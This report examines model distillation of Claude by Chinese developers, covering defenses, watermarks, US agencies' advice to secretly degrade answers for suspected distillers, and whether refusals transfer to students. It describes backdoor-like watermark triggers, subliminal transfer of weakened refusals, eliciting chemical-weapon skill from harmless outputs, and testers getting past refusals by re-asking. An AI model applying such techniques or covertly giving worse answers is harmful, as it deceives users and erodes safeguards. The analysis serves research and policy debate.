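Customers would get correct answers, but the company would have deliberately made the explanations worse to learn from. This might also harm people who read them to learn mathematics, and a test of the teacher model's accuracy would not detect that harm. Running a second model on every answer also takes time and money.

Jiang's results were much less encouraging. Besides removing the working, Jiang tried paraphrasing the teacher's answers, cutting them short, and replacing up to 30 percent of them with plausible wrong ones. Counting each strength of a method separately, Jiang tested nine defenses on mathematics, programming and conversation. Removing the working caused a large drop in mathematics, but every other score was between 7 percent below and 3 percent above that of a student trained without any defense.

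The student model solved 69.4 percent of the mathematics problems with the heaviest paraphrasing and 67.8 percent with none. Wrong answers mainly lowered its conversation score, which fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 at the highest rate of wrong answers.

Part of the difference is that Jiang's paraphrasing was meant to preserve the content, while Ma and colleagues designed theirs to spoil it for training. Jiang's student model was also capable before training on the teacher's answers, and it may have kept those abilities, which would make any defense look weak.

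### Tests against a passive distiller

Libon and colleagues argue that such figures mean little without a description of the distiller. Most experiments, including those by Jiang and by Ma and colleagues, assume a distiller who asks each question once and trains on every answer. A real developer can ask again, discard bad answers and clean up the rest.

Libon and colleagues propose that every test should specify how many requests the distiller can make, how many different questions it has, and what the API lets it send and see. Requests and questions are counted separately because a distiller can repeat a question just by paying for another answer, while good new questions are hard to produce. What the API allows changes when a company redesigns its product. For example, Anthropic stopped letting customers write the opening words of Claude's reply starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet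 4.6.

Libon and colleagues applied this to antidistillation sampling, a well-known defense that changes how the teacher picks each token, favoring those that should make a student worse according to an estimate based on a stand-in student. In the original tests, it lowered the student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by 20 percent. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,231 mathematics questions and one answer to each, but deleted repetitive passages before training. This made the student significantly more accurate, without additional requests or knowledge of how the defense works.

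Javaheri and colleagues tested the same defense at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers. They also did better than a model given reinforcement learning without distillation, so the altered answers were still worth collecting. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, but it made the teacher so bad that nobody would pay for it. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a company could accept even the 10 percent loss.

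Neither group tested the rewriting method of Ma and colleagues, so it may work better than the defenses they did test. But its 61.3 percent figure comes from student models that received no reinforcement learning afterward, and other defenses measured that way have looked stronger than they were. Libon and colleagues warn that if governments or investors believe a defense works because it passed a weak test, they may see less need to pay for a better one.

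### Marking the student

A watermark can help prove that distillation took place, but it does not prevent it. The company hides a signal in its model's answers, and a student model trained on those answers will pick it up. Most text watermarks slightly change how often a model chooses certain words. This method produces some false alarms and tends to fail when someone rephrases the text.

Ma and colleagues instead rewrite the reasoning so that it links a chosen trigger to a chosen response. A student trained on the rewritten text gives that response when it sees the trigger, and other models almost never do. In their tests, a few questions were enough to identify a student, with almost no false alarms. The watermark is designed to leave the accuracy of both teacher and student almost unchanged, so it has very little effect on honest customers.

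A watermark could provide direct evidence of what a Chinese model was trained on, which the American accusations lack. Anyone can download an open-weight model and query it, so outsiders could check for one without access to either company's records.

A watermark would show that a model had trained on Claude's answers, but not who had collected them or whether the developer knew where they came from. SenseTime, for example, bought its transcripts from data vendors. To convince outsiders, a company would also have to reveal the trigger, and developers could then remove it from their training data. Ma and colleagues assumed that the student model learns from one teacher, but the accused companies are said to have used several and to have filtered what they collected.

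### Secretly worse answers for suspects

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful to them. According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggest giving less thorough reasoning, reaching answers in different but correct ways, and changing the style. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that companies should do this only when they are highly confident that a request is malicious, and should not tell the user.

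The secrecy matters because a distiller that loses its account will open another, while one that gets slightly worse answers without noticing may keep paying for them and training on them. But the agencies also say that Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of answers and detecting such countermeasures.

The secrecy makes any mistake worse for honest customers. A customer whose account is closed by mistake can complain, but one who secretly receives worse answers may base a program or a business decision on them and blame the model, or never notice.

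Such mistakes can be common even if the detector is good. Suppose a company has a million accounts and distillers control 5,000 of them. A detector that catches 95 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else would flag 4,750 distillers and 4,975 honest customers. If it wrongly flagged only 0.05 percent, about one in ten flagged accounts would still belong to an honest customer.

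Weaker answers are most likely to hurt people whose work resembles distillation. A large business may send thousands of similar requests, and a researcher who measures models may send long lists of hard problems with known solutions. If the researcher's account receives weaker answers, the published results will be wrong. The agencies say that companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but a company first has to recognize which users they are. SecureWorld adds that because the recommendation is public, any heavy user may now wonder whether their answers are worse than other people's.

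The experiments suggest that the gentler changes would also achieve little. Changes of style resemble the paraphrasing that had no effect on Jiang's student model. Weakening the reasoning should do more damage to a distilled model, but it would also do more harm to a customer wrongly suspected. The case for altering answers is therefore strongest when a company is almost certain who the user is, but it could then ban the account instead. Altering the answers is better than a ban only if the distiller fails to notice.

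Some changes to what a model receives or returns are already in use. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that Anthropic was adding descriptions of made-up tools to the model's instructions in some sessions and summarizing the model's reasoning between actions.

### A market that is hard to close

Uren argues that the United States cannot stop distillation because it cannot close the market that supplies it. Many people in China, including students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, want American models and will pay for them. An industry helps them get around the barriers by supplying accounts, foreign phone numbers and ways to pay. Its customers may pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price.

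Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk and split one subscription among many users. They also sell records of their customers' requests and Claude's answers to Chinese developers. Their business would exist without these sales, so catching the distillers would not end it. Uren concludes that only a measure as drastic as cutting off everyone would work, because the market will adapt to anything milder. Uren sees more promise in penalties against particular companies, but doubts that Washington would risk damaging its relations with Beijing.

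This is a strong argument that some of Claude's answers will always reach Chinese developers, but a weaker one that defenses achieve nothing, because resellers' records are not ideal training material. They contain the questions customers happened to ask, usually with summaries in place of Claude's full reasoning. Uren also notes that some resellers charge for a frontier model but secretly use a cheaper one, so a developer may buy answers from a model it could have run itself.

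Uren was writing in July 2026, before Anthropic introduced preserved thinking and tightened its identity checks. The November reports that safeguards had slowed Z.AI and Moonshot are some evidence that blocking has an effect. They do not suggest that either company has stopped distilling.

### What it means to raise the cost

If a company cannot prevent distillation, it can still try to make it more expensive. The basic calculation is:

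$$\text{cost per usable answer} = \frac{\text{price per answer} + \text{cost of checking it}}{\text{share of answers that are usable}}$$

A million long answers from Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $215,000 at the official price, or roughly 22 cents each. Through a reseller that charges 70 to 90 percent less, they would cost about $22,000 to $65,000. If defenses eliminated that discount and made nine out of ten answers useless, a million usable answers would cost $2.15 million, not counting the cost of checking which ones are usable. That is at least 33 times the reseller's price, but only about 2 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

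Higher costs alone are therefore unlikely to deter a large developer. Once distillation costs more than the next cheapest source of similar material, such as worked solutions from hired experts, the developer can switch to that source, and better defenses add nothing more to its costs.

Delays may matter more. A developer distilling a model has to replace banned accounts, find new ways around each change, and check for altered answers. Losing a month is significant when the best Chinese models trail American ones by several months, and a large budget cannot always make up for it. But Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, so a defense that only halves the number of exchanges may have little effect.

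The clearest success so far is limited to cybersecurity. Anthropic's Fable models have strict safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests, no matter who sends them. Zhipu tried to distill Fable's hacking skills and gave up after the safeguards degraded its attempts. Javaheri and colleagues think such safeguards are sensible in a field this dangerous, even though honest security workers lose access too. A company could hardly refuse all requests for mathematics or programming in the same way.

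Even then, Zhipu kept to its plan and switched to models that its staff considered less well protected, and Moonshot reportedly changed targets too. Unless American developers strengthen their defenses together, the best-protected company may mostly divert distillers to its competitors.

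## Do distilled copies lose the original's safeguards?

Anthropic's main safety objection to distillation is that it copies a model's capabilities but not its protections against misuse. In February 2026 the company wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and that the danger would multiply if developers published the weights. By September it was more definite, writing that the safeguards "do not transfer".

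Whether that is right depends on the safeguard. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them, and they monitor accounts for signs of misuse and ban offenders. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that the leading US companies combine several such safeguards, with mixed success.

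| Safeguard | Where it is | Can a student learn it from answers? | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the model's weights | Possibly | Users can remove them |
| Filters | In the provider's software | No | They work only if the user installs them |
| Account monitoring | In the provider's records | No | Nobody can monitor private copies |

A Chinese developer that trains on Claude's answers does not get Anthropic's filters or account monitoring, and has to build its own. Anthropic's claim is therefore true of those two safeguards, but it is harder to determine whether it is true of trained refusals.

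### Do refusals pass to the student?

A developer can deliberately use distillation to teach refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes distilling them from a teacher model altered to refuse nearly every request. The student models became safer without copying the teacher's tendency to refuse harmless requests.

However, a developer that wants Claude's programming skills has little reason to collect refusals. It asks about code, which Claude rarely has reason to refuse, and would probably discard any refusal as a failed answer. So the question is whether the copy can pick up Claude's tendency to refuse from answers that contain no refusals.

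Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teacher models to refuse only requests containing a particular set of words. The teachers refused at least 99 percent of those requests. Four student models then learned from the teachers' answers to ordinary questions, and they refused only about 1 percent of requests containing those words. When the students learned from the teachers' full probabilities instead, they refused an average of 57.5 percent.

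The 1 percent result is the relevant one for Claude's customers, because they receive text. But real refusals depend on what a request means, not on a secret set of words, and the largest model in the experiment had only 4 billion weights.

Further training can also weaken a student's existing refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three models into smaller ones from the same families, using harmless instructions. Both teachers and students had already had safety training. The table shows how often the students complied with harmful requests in the HarmBench test.

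| Student | Before | After fine-tuning without a teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Fine-tuning on the same instructions without a teacher also weakened the safeguards, so distillation is not the only cause. The damage also depended on formatting. When the researchers left out the markers that separate a user's words from the model's, the distilled Qwen model complied with only 17.8 percent of the harmful requests, almost the same as before distillation.

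These students learned partly from their teachers' probabilities, which a customer of Claude cannot see. But the results suggest that a developer should repeat its safety training after distilling, even if both models were safe beforehand.

### Subliminal learning

Some traits can pass from teacher to student through text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes answers "cat".

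Mansurov and colleagues note that subliminal learning of this kind requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Qwen and Kimi do not share one with Claude, so they should not pick up Claude's refusals, or any hidden flaws it has, in this way.

It may matter more when a developer distills one version of a model into another. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two models and collected their answers to harmless prompts. They trained fresh copies of the same models on those answers, and measured how much of the weakness had passed on:

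$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{weakened}} - S_{\text{normal}}}{T_{\text{weakened}} - T_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here *S* and *T* are the percentages of harmful requests that the student and the teacher comply with. "Weakened" and "normal" describe the teacher's condition for both *S* and *T*. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher's compliance rose from 4 to 92 percent. Its student complied with 60 percent, compared with 6 percent for a student of the normal teacher, so *τ* was 54/88, or 0.61. Llama 2 was more resistant. The Llama 2 student complied with only 5 percent of harmful requests when its teacher complied with 45 percent, and *τ* reached 0.32 at the strongest setting.

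Subliminal learning may be fragile, though. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. They did not find it when they trained all the weights. König and colleagues also used a form of LoRA, so their ratios may not apply to a company that trains all of its models' weights.

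Ordinary written answers can pass a trait from one model to another, even when the two have different base models. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to accept a risk of harming people in pursuit of a goal, and another to avoid it. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and student models with different bases trained on their correct answers.

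In a test that set an employer's goals against human safety, a student model from IBM's Granite family avoided harm 51.5 percent of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1 percent after learning from the other. About 2 percent of the tokens, often ordinary words, accounted for much of the difference. The effect was weaker with teachers from the French company Mistral.

Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on how often students refused harmful requests, but their teachers hardly differed on those tests, so there was little difference to pass on. Some of Claude's general caution might therefore reach a Chinese model through answers about code, though nobody has tested this. Even then, a model that chooses cautiously in an invented dilemma might still help build a weapon.

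### Do dangerous abilities pass without dangerous questions?

Anthropic also argues that a student model can become dangerous without training on dangerous material, because distillation transfers general reasoning ability, which helps with nearly every task. It says its own research found that distilled models can help people reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it gives no figures.

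In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, fine-tuned open-weight models on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. The best result came from Llama 3.3 70B, which made up 38.8 percent of the gap between its original score and Claude's. When fine-tuned on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, it made up 71.1 percent of the same gap.

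The researchers started from versions of the open models that never refused, so they measured ability, not the loss of safeguards. An AI model scored the answers. It agreed with human experts on 88 percent of comparisons but caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted, so the percentages are rough.

The benefit depended heavily on the subject. In a separate comparison, answers from a closely related part of chemistry closed 33.7 percent of the gap, while biology closed 16.9 percent and inorganic chemistry 11.2 percent. This supports Anthropic's claim that harmless answers can be enough, but it doesn't show that answers on any harmless subject would work.

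A developer that collects only Claude's programming answers would probably gain little help with chemical weapons. It could gain more help with hacking, because finding flaws in software is close to ordinary programming. But hacking skill does not automatically follow from coding skill, since Kimi K3 was much better at coding than at cyber tasks.

Claude's safeguards still made some difference. When Kaunismaa and colleagues trained the model on answers about chemical weapons, the kind safeguards are meant to block, it closed 50.9 percent of the gap, compared with 33.7 percent without those answers. Refusing the dangerous questions therefore removed about a third of the benefit.

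### What tests of Chinese models found

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refuses some harmful requests, according to tests by the American government. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

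GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, refusing none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. The findings are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly refuses requests whose wording makes a bad purpose obvious.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI found that it completed an average of 17 of the network attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused cyber tasks, but the institute's testers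 got past the refusals by asking again.

These tests show how easily someone could misuse the models, but not whether distillation made misuse easier. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with only the model's trained refusals, while the American models also had their companies' filters. The comparison is realistic for users, but it does not isolate trained refusals, the one kind of safeguard a distilled model might have learned from the original.

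Chinese models were also weak at refusing dangerous requests before the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3 percent of dangerous chemistry questions and Qwen-2.5-72B refused 1.3 percent, while Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.7 percent. Both Chinese models came out in 2024. A simpler explanation than distillation is that their developers put less effort into making them refuse such requests.

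Chinese testers have found problems too. In July 2025, the government-backed institute CAICT rated nine of 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to DeepSeek, but also to the American company xAI and France's Mistral.

### Zhipu looks for a teacher

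Zhipu's work on GLM-5.3 is the clearest reported attempt to copy a dangerous skill. Anthropic says Zhipu's researchers based their hacking exercises on public records of software flaws and turned to less protected American models after giving up on Claude Fable.

In this case, GLM-5.3 would not have inherited Fable's safeguards, but those safeguards kept it from learning Fable's hacking skills.

GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu said it had trained the model by letting it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. Such practice can make a model better than the models it learned from, and Anthropic does not estimate how much of the result came from training on American models' answers.

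OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with skills like these would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because in 41 exploit tasks Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target. The best American models, with their filters off, did so in 20 tasks on average. But GLM-5.3 is a different model with special training in cyber tasks, so Kimi K3's results may not apply to it.

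### Can the developer add its own safeguards?

A distilled model does not have to stay unprotected. GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious cyber requests, whether or not Zhipu trained it to. Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's protections, and gave selected security partners early access. American companies take similar precautions.

But safety training after distillation may not fully undo a bad teacher's influence. When Tang and Yen trained their student models to prefer safer responses, students of the harm-accepting teacher became more cautious but remained less cautious than students of the original Qwen model. Another common method, fine-tuning on examples of safe behavior, made students avoid harm less often in the same test.

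Claude is not a harm-accepting teacher, so this problem should be smaller for a developer that copies it. Such a developer mainly needs the will and the money to do the safety work. Anthropic's claim that safeguards do not transfer is therefore a reason to check which safeguards a Chinese developer has added, but it does not prove that the developer has added none.

### Is open release the real problem?

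A developer's safeguards protect a model only while the developer controls it. UK AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, and that monitoring and bans cannot cover copies on private computers. Zhipu acknowledged that once GLM-5.3's weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used the model.

This would be true even if Zhipu had never distilled anything. American open-weight models have the same weakness. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that malicious users could fine-tune the models to make them more harmful. OpenAI tried this before release and found that the larger model still did not reach its "High" danger level in biology, chemistry or hacking. It also judged that releasing the model was unlikely to advance open-weight biological capabilities much, because other open models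 were about as good on most tests.

The objection is right that users can strip out safeguards because the weights are published, not because the model was distilled. But distillation can still add to the risk, because releasing a more capable model is more dangerous. For example, distillation might let a developer publish a better hacking model than it could have built alone.

Weaker safeguards can also help defenders. When Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, investigated a breach of its systems, guardrails kept American models from helping. According to Axios, the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

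### Would the same risk arrive anyway?

Chinese developers can also build dangerous abilities by themselves, as Zhipu's own training for GLM-5.3 suggests. Stopping distillation would then only delay the risk.

A delay still helps, because while open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills, defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. That lead is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to UK AISI. If distillation helped shorten it, it left defenders less time, but nobody has measured how much less.

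A few extra months should also help more against hacking than against biological weapons, because a company can often fix its software in weeks, while a new vaccine or treatment usually takes much longer to develop.

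## Is it illegal, and what have governments done?

No US statute forbids distillation itself. Even the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to punish unauthorized distillation, calls training with the owner's permission a legitimate research method. If the accused Chinese companies broke the law, they most likely did so when they gained access to Claude through false identities, unauthorized accounts, and possibly stolen API keys.

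As of February 2026, Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). American companies have mostly asked the government to act instead. The best guide to how a case might go is therefore rulings on other subjects, including phone listings, insurance quotes and a police database.

### Breach of contract

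Anthropic would have to prove that a company agreed to its terms, broke them and caused a loss. The breach would be the easiest of these to prove, because the terms forbid both training a competing model and using Claude from China.

It is harder to prove that a company agreed to the terms. A company that opens accounts under false names still accepts them, but Anthropic has to show who was behind the accounts. SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts from data vendors, may never have accepted any terms. Anthropic could accuse it of inducing others to break their contracts, but would have to show that SenseTime knew about those contracts.

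Anthropic's loss is also hard to calculate, because somebody usually paid for the answers, even if at a discount. Anthropic would have to estimate how much business it lost because distillation improved a competitor's model, and researchers disagree about how much distillation helps.

In the United States, federal copyright law may also block these contract claims, because contracts fall under state law and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a contract that barred a buyer from reselling phone listings, which cannot be copyrighted. But in 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts, partly because X was trying to control material it did not own. Claude's customers accept terms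 before they get anything, so *ProCD* seems the closer precedent. However, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley thought courts might well refuse to enforce AI companies' terms, especially those that restrict competition.

### Copyright

To win a copyright case, Anthropic would have to own the copyright in Claude's answers, and it probably doesn't. US copyright law requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which concerned a picture that its owner said an AI system had made by itself. An answer that Claude writes to an automated request has no obvious human author either. Anthropic would also be claiming rights that its terms give to customers who follow the rules.

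Chinese law might help Anthropic even less. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized copyright in an AI-generated image but awarded it to the user who wrote the prompts. If courts applied the same reasoning to text, they would favor whoever sent the requests to Claude.

Nor does a student model contain a copy of its teacher's weights, and copyright does not protect a skill or a method.

### Trade secrets

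The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner must show that someone acquired it by improper means, which include misrepresentation. The law expressly allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. A distiller who uses false accounts is arguably both reverse engineering the model and using misrepresentation to get access to it.

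Anthropic sells Claude's ordinary answers to anyone it accepts as a customer, so a single answer is hardly a secret. The most useful precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), which involved a company with a secret database of insurance rates. Anyone could get a quote on its website, but a hacker working for a competitor used a program to collect millions. The appeals court held that taking enough public quotes could amount to taking the secret database.

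Millions of exchanges with Claude resemble those quotes, except that the quotes reproduced part of the database itself. A distiller gets a model that behaves somewhat like Claude, without learning Claude's weights. Anthropic would therefore have to persuade a court that an ability can be a trade secret even when the company sells access to it.

Anthropic has a better case over reasoning traces than over ordinary answers because it hides the traces. It says DeepSeek and Moonshot found a way to turn coded references back into Claude's readable reasoning. Doing that is much more like taking a secret than keeping the answers to questions is.

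### Computer misuse and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization or to exceed the access one has. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not violated the law, because he was entitled to see the information and his purpose did not matter. A customer with a valid account who secretly trains a model on the answers is in much the same position.

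A company that comes back after a ban can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a violation because Power kept collecting data after Facebook had sent it a warning letter and blocked its network addresses. Anthropic says that Alibaba moved its traffic to new accounts after a ban, which would fit this precedent if Anthropic could show that Alibaba controlled both the banned accounts and the new ones. A formal letter to Alibaba would strengthen the case.

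Prosecutors could also charge wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to obtain money or property by lying. Here the lie would be about the customer's identity and location. Having paid for access might not be a defense, because in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) the Supreme Court held that lying to win a contract can be fraud even if the liar did not mean to cause a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the lie mattered to Anthropic and that access to Claude counts as property.

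Cases involving stolen API keys or payment cards would be simpler, since using them is a crime regardless of how the model's answers are used. But the person who used them may be a reseller, and a developer that bought the answers could say it didn't know about the theft. China also has no extradition treaty with the United States, so even a strong criminal case might never reach trial.

Fraud is the most promising of these theories, but it has little to do with distillation. A student in Shanghai who gives a false address to get homework help tells the same kind of lie as a developer who gives one to collect millions of answers. But an American startup that signs up under its own name and trains a competitor on Claude's answers breaks its contract without deceiving anyone about who it is.

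### Did Anthropic do the same to authors?

Lichtenberg reported that the reaction to Anthropic's February accusations was notably skeptical because the company had itself been sued for collecting books and Reddit posts. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that media organizations and artists are still suing American AI companies over their training data.

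AI companies defend training on other people's work by arguing that a model learns from text and does not simply resell it. Alibaba could make the same argument about training Qwen on Claude's answers. In both cases, a company used material it had not made, without permission, to build a product that competes with its source. Alibaba's position is better in two respects. Anthropic usually received some payment for Claude's answers, but authors received nothing until they sued. And unlike authors, who hold copyright in their books, Anthropic probably holds none in Claude's answers.

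Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a suit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Three months earlier, Judge William Alsup had ruled in the case that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

Saying that the law treats the two cases differently is a weak reply to the objection, because Alsup's distinction also fits the Chinese companies rather well. On his reasoning, Anthropic was entitled to train but was liable for how it had acquired some of the books. Distillation is likewise lawful in itself, but the Chinese companies may be liable for how they got the answers. Alsup's ruling also doesn't settle whether training on copyrighted work is lawful. In February 2025, another federal judge decided that Ross Intelligence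 had infringed copyright by using Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing research tool.

A better reply is that companies collecting public web pages generally do not deceive anyone by pretending to be thousands of different people, replacing their identities when someone objects, or passing off another company's answers as their own. But downloading books from a pirate library is also dishonest, and Chinese developers have no honest way to buy Claude. Anthropic forbids even honest American customers from training a competing model on Claude's answers, so it would still have a complaint if the false accounts disappeared.

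The security argument is different because a copy of Claude's hacking skills might help someone attack a power grid, which a copy of a novel would not. This is a good reason for a government to care about distillation even if it thinks Anthropic treated authors badly. But it applies only to dangerous abilities, and most of the reported campaigns sought ordinary programming, reasoning and tool use. It also doesn't depend on ownership, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous if its developer built it without copying anyone.

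The objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that Chinese developers stole something that belonged to Anthropic. It weakens the complaint about false accounts much less, because Anthropic's treatment of authors does not entitle anyone to deceive the company.

### What Washington has proposed

The US government began to respond in April. Michael Kratsios's memo, NSTM-4, offers American developers help with their defenses, but on penalties it promises only to "explore a range of measures", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

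Congress has produced several bills, but none of those in the table had become law by the latest date shown.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (House) | Publish a list of offenders and allow sanctions | Committee approval in April; drafted as an amendment in June |
| BLADE Act (Senate) | Identify offenders and allow export controls and sanctions | Introduced August 5 |
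| China FIREWALL Act (House) | Bar federal agencies from Chinese models and software built on them | Introduced October 1 |
| Senate defense bill, section 1651 | Bar the Pentagon from many Chinese models and their derivatives | Still a proposal in mid-October |
| AI Cyber Defense Act (House) | Write voluntary standards against distillation attacks | Announced October 22 |

The House's model-theft bill goes furthest in defining the offense. It covers foreigners who extract a closed American model's capabilities, without permission, to train another model, and who evade access controls, use false credentials or break terms that specifically forbid such training. Any one of those three is enough, so a foreign company that signed up under its real name and paid full price could still be listed as an offender for breaking the terms. Anthropic and OpenAI write those terms, so they would partly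 decide whose conduct the government may punish. An American startup that did the same thing would not be listed.

Officials could infer a company's purpose from the number and timing of its requests, the skills it asked about, and its use of coordinated accounts. Anthropic has this kind of evidence. But an organization that tests models might produce similar traffic, so it matters who reviews the evidence.

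The State Department would have 180 days to identify offenders and the networks that sell them accounts. The government would then vote on adding companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American exporters generally need a license to supply. As introduced, the bill requires that vote only for campaigns after the first assessment, so a company could avoid it by stopping. The president could separately freeze any offender's American assets, but would not have to. Just Security argues that this discretion is useful because a threat the president can withdraw gives Chinese companies a reason to change.

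Just Security also considers the assessment itself useful, because the public record does not show how much any particular developer relies on distillation. An official finding might supply that evidence, though official findings can contain errors, as the dates in the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI show.

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22. In June, its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, had similar text drafted as an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Just Security had expected that Congress might add it to the annual defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October.

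Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Senate counterpart with two colleagues on August 5. The bill would combine public exposure with export controls by the Commerce Department and sanctions by the Treasury, according to Hagerty's office (*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). One of those colleagues, Tim Scott, chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was one of the two senators to whom Anthropic addressed its letter about Alibaba.

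The milder AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for companies. Its Republican sponsor, Pat Harrigan, told Johnson that China could stay 6 to 12 months behind by distilling American models "for 5 to 10% of the spend". That implies a ten- to twentyfold saving, which is higher than Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation probably saves less than tenfold.

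Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the Senate's defense proposal could bar the Pentagon from using some American models. Its ban on restricted Chinese models would also cover models substantially derived from them, including through distillation. The ban might therefore apply to the coding models that Nvidia's researchers trained on answers from MiniMax and Alibaba models.

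Antitrust law is a less obvious obstacle. Competitors that exchange information risk being accused of collusion, so company lawyers are cautious about letting Anthropic and OpenAI compare suspicious accounts. According to Just Security, such exchanges would probably be legal but would need checking case by case. It recommends the approach the United States took to cyberattacks. In 2014, the antitrust agencies declared that sharing information about them was generally acceptable, and Congress wrote that position into law the next year.

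### The debate over blacklisting

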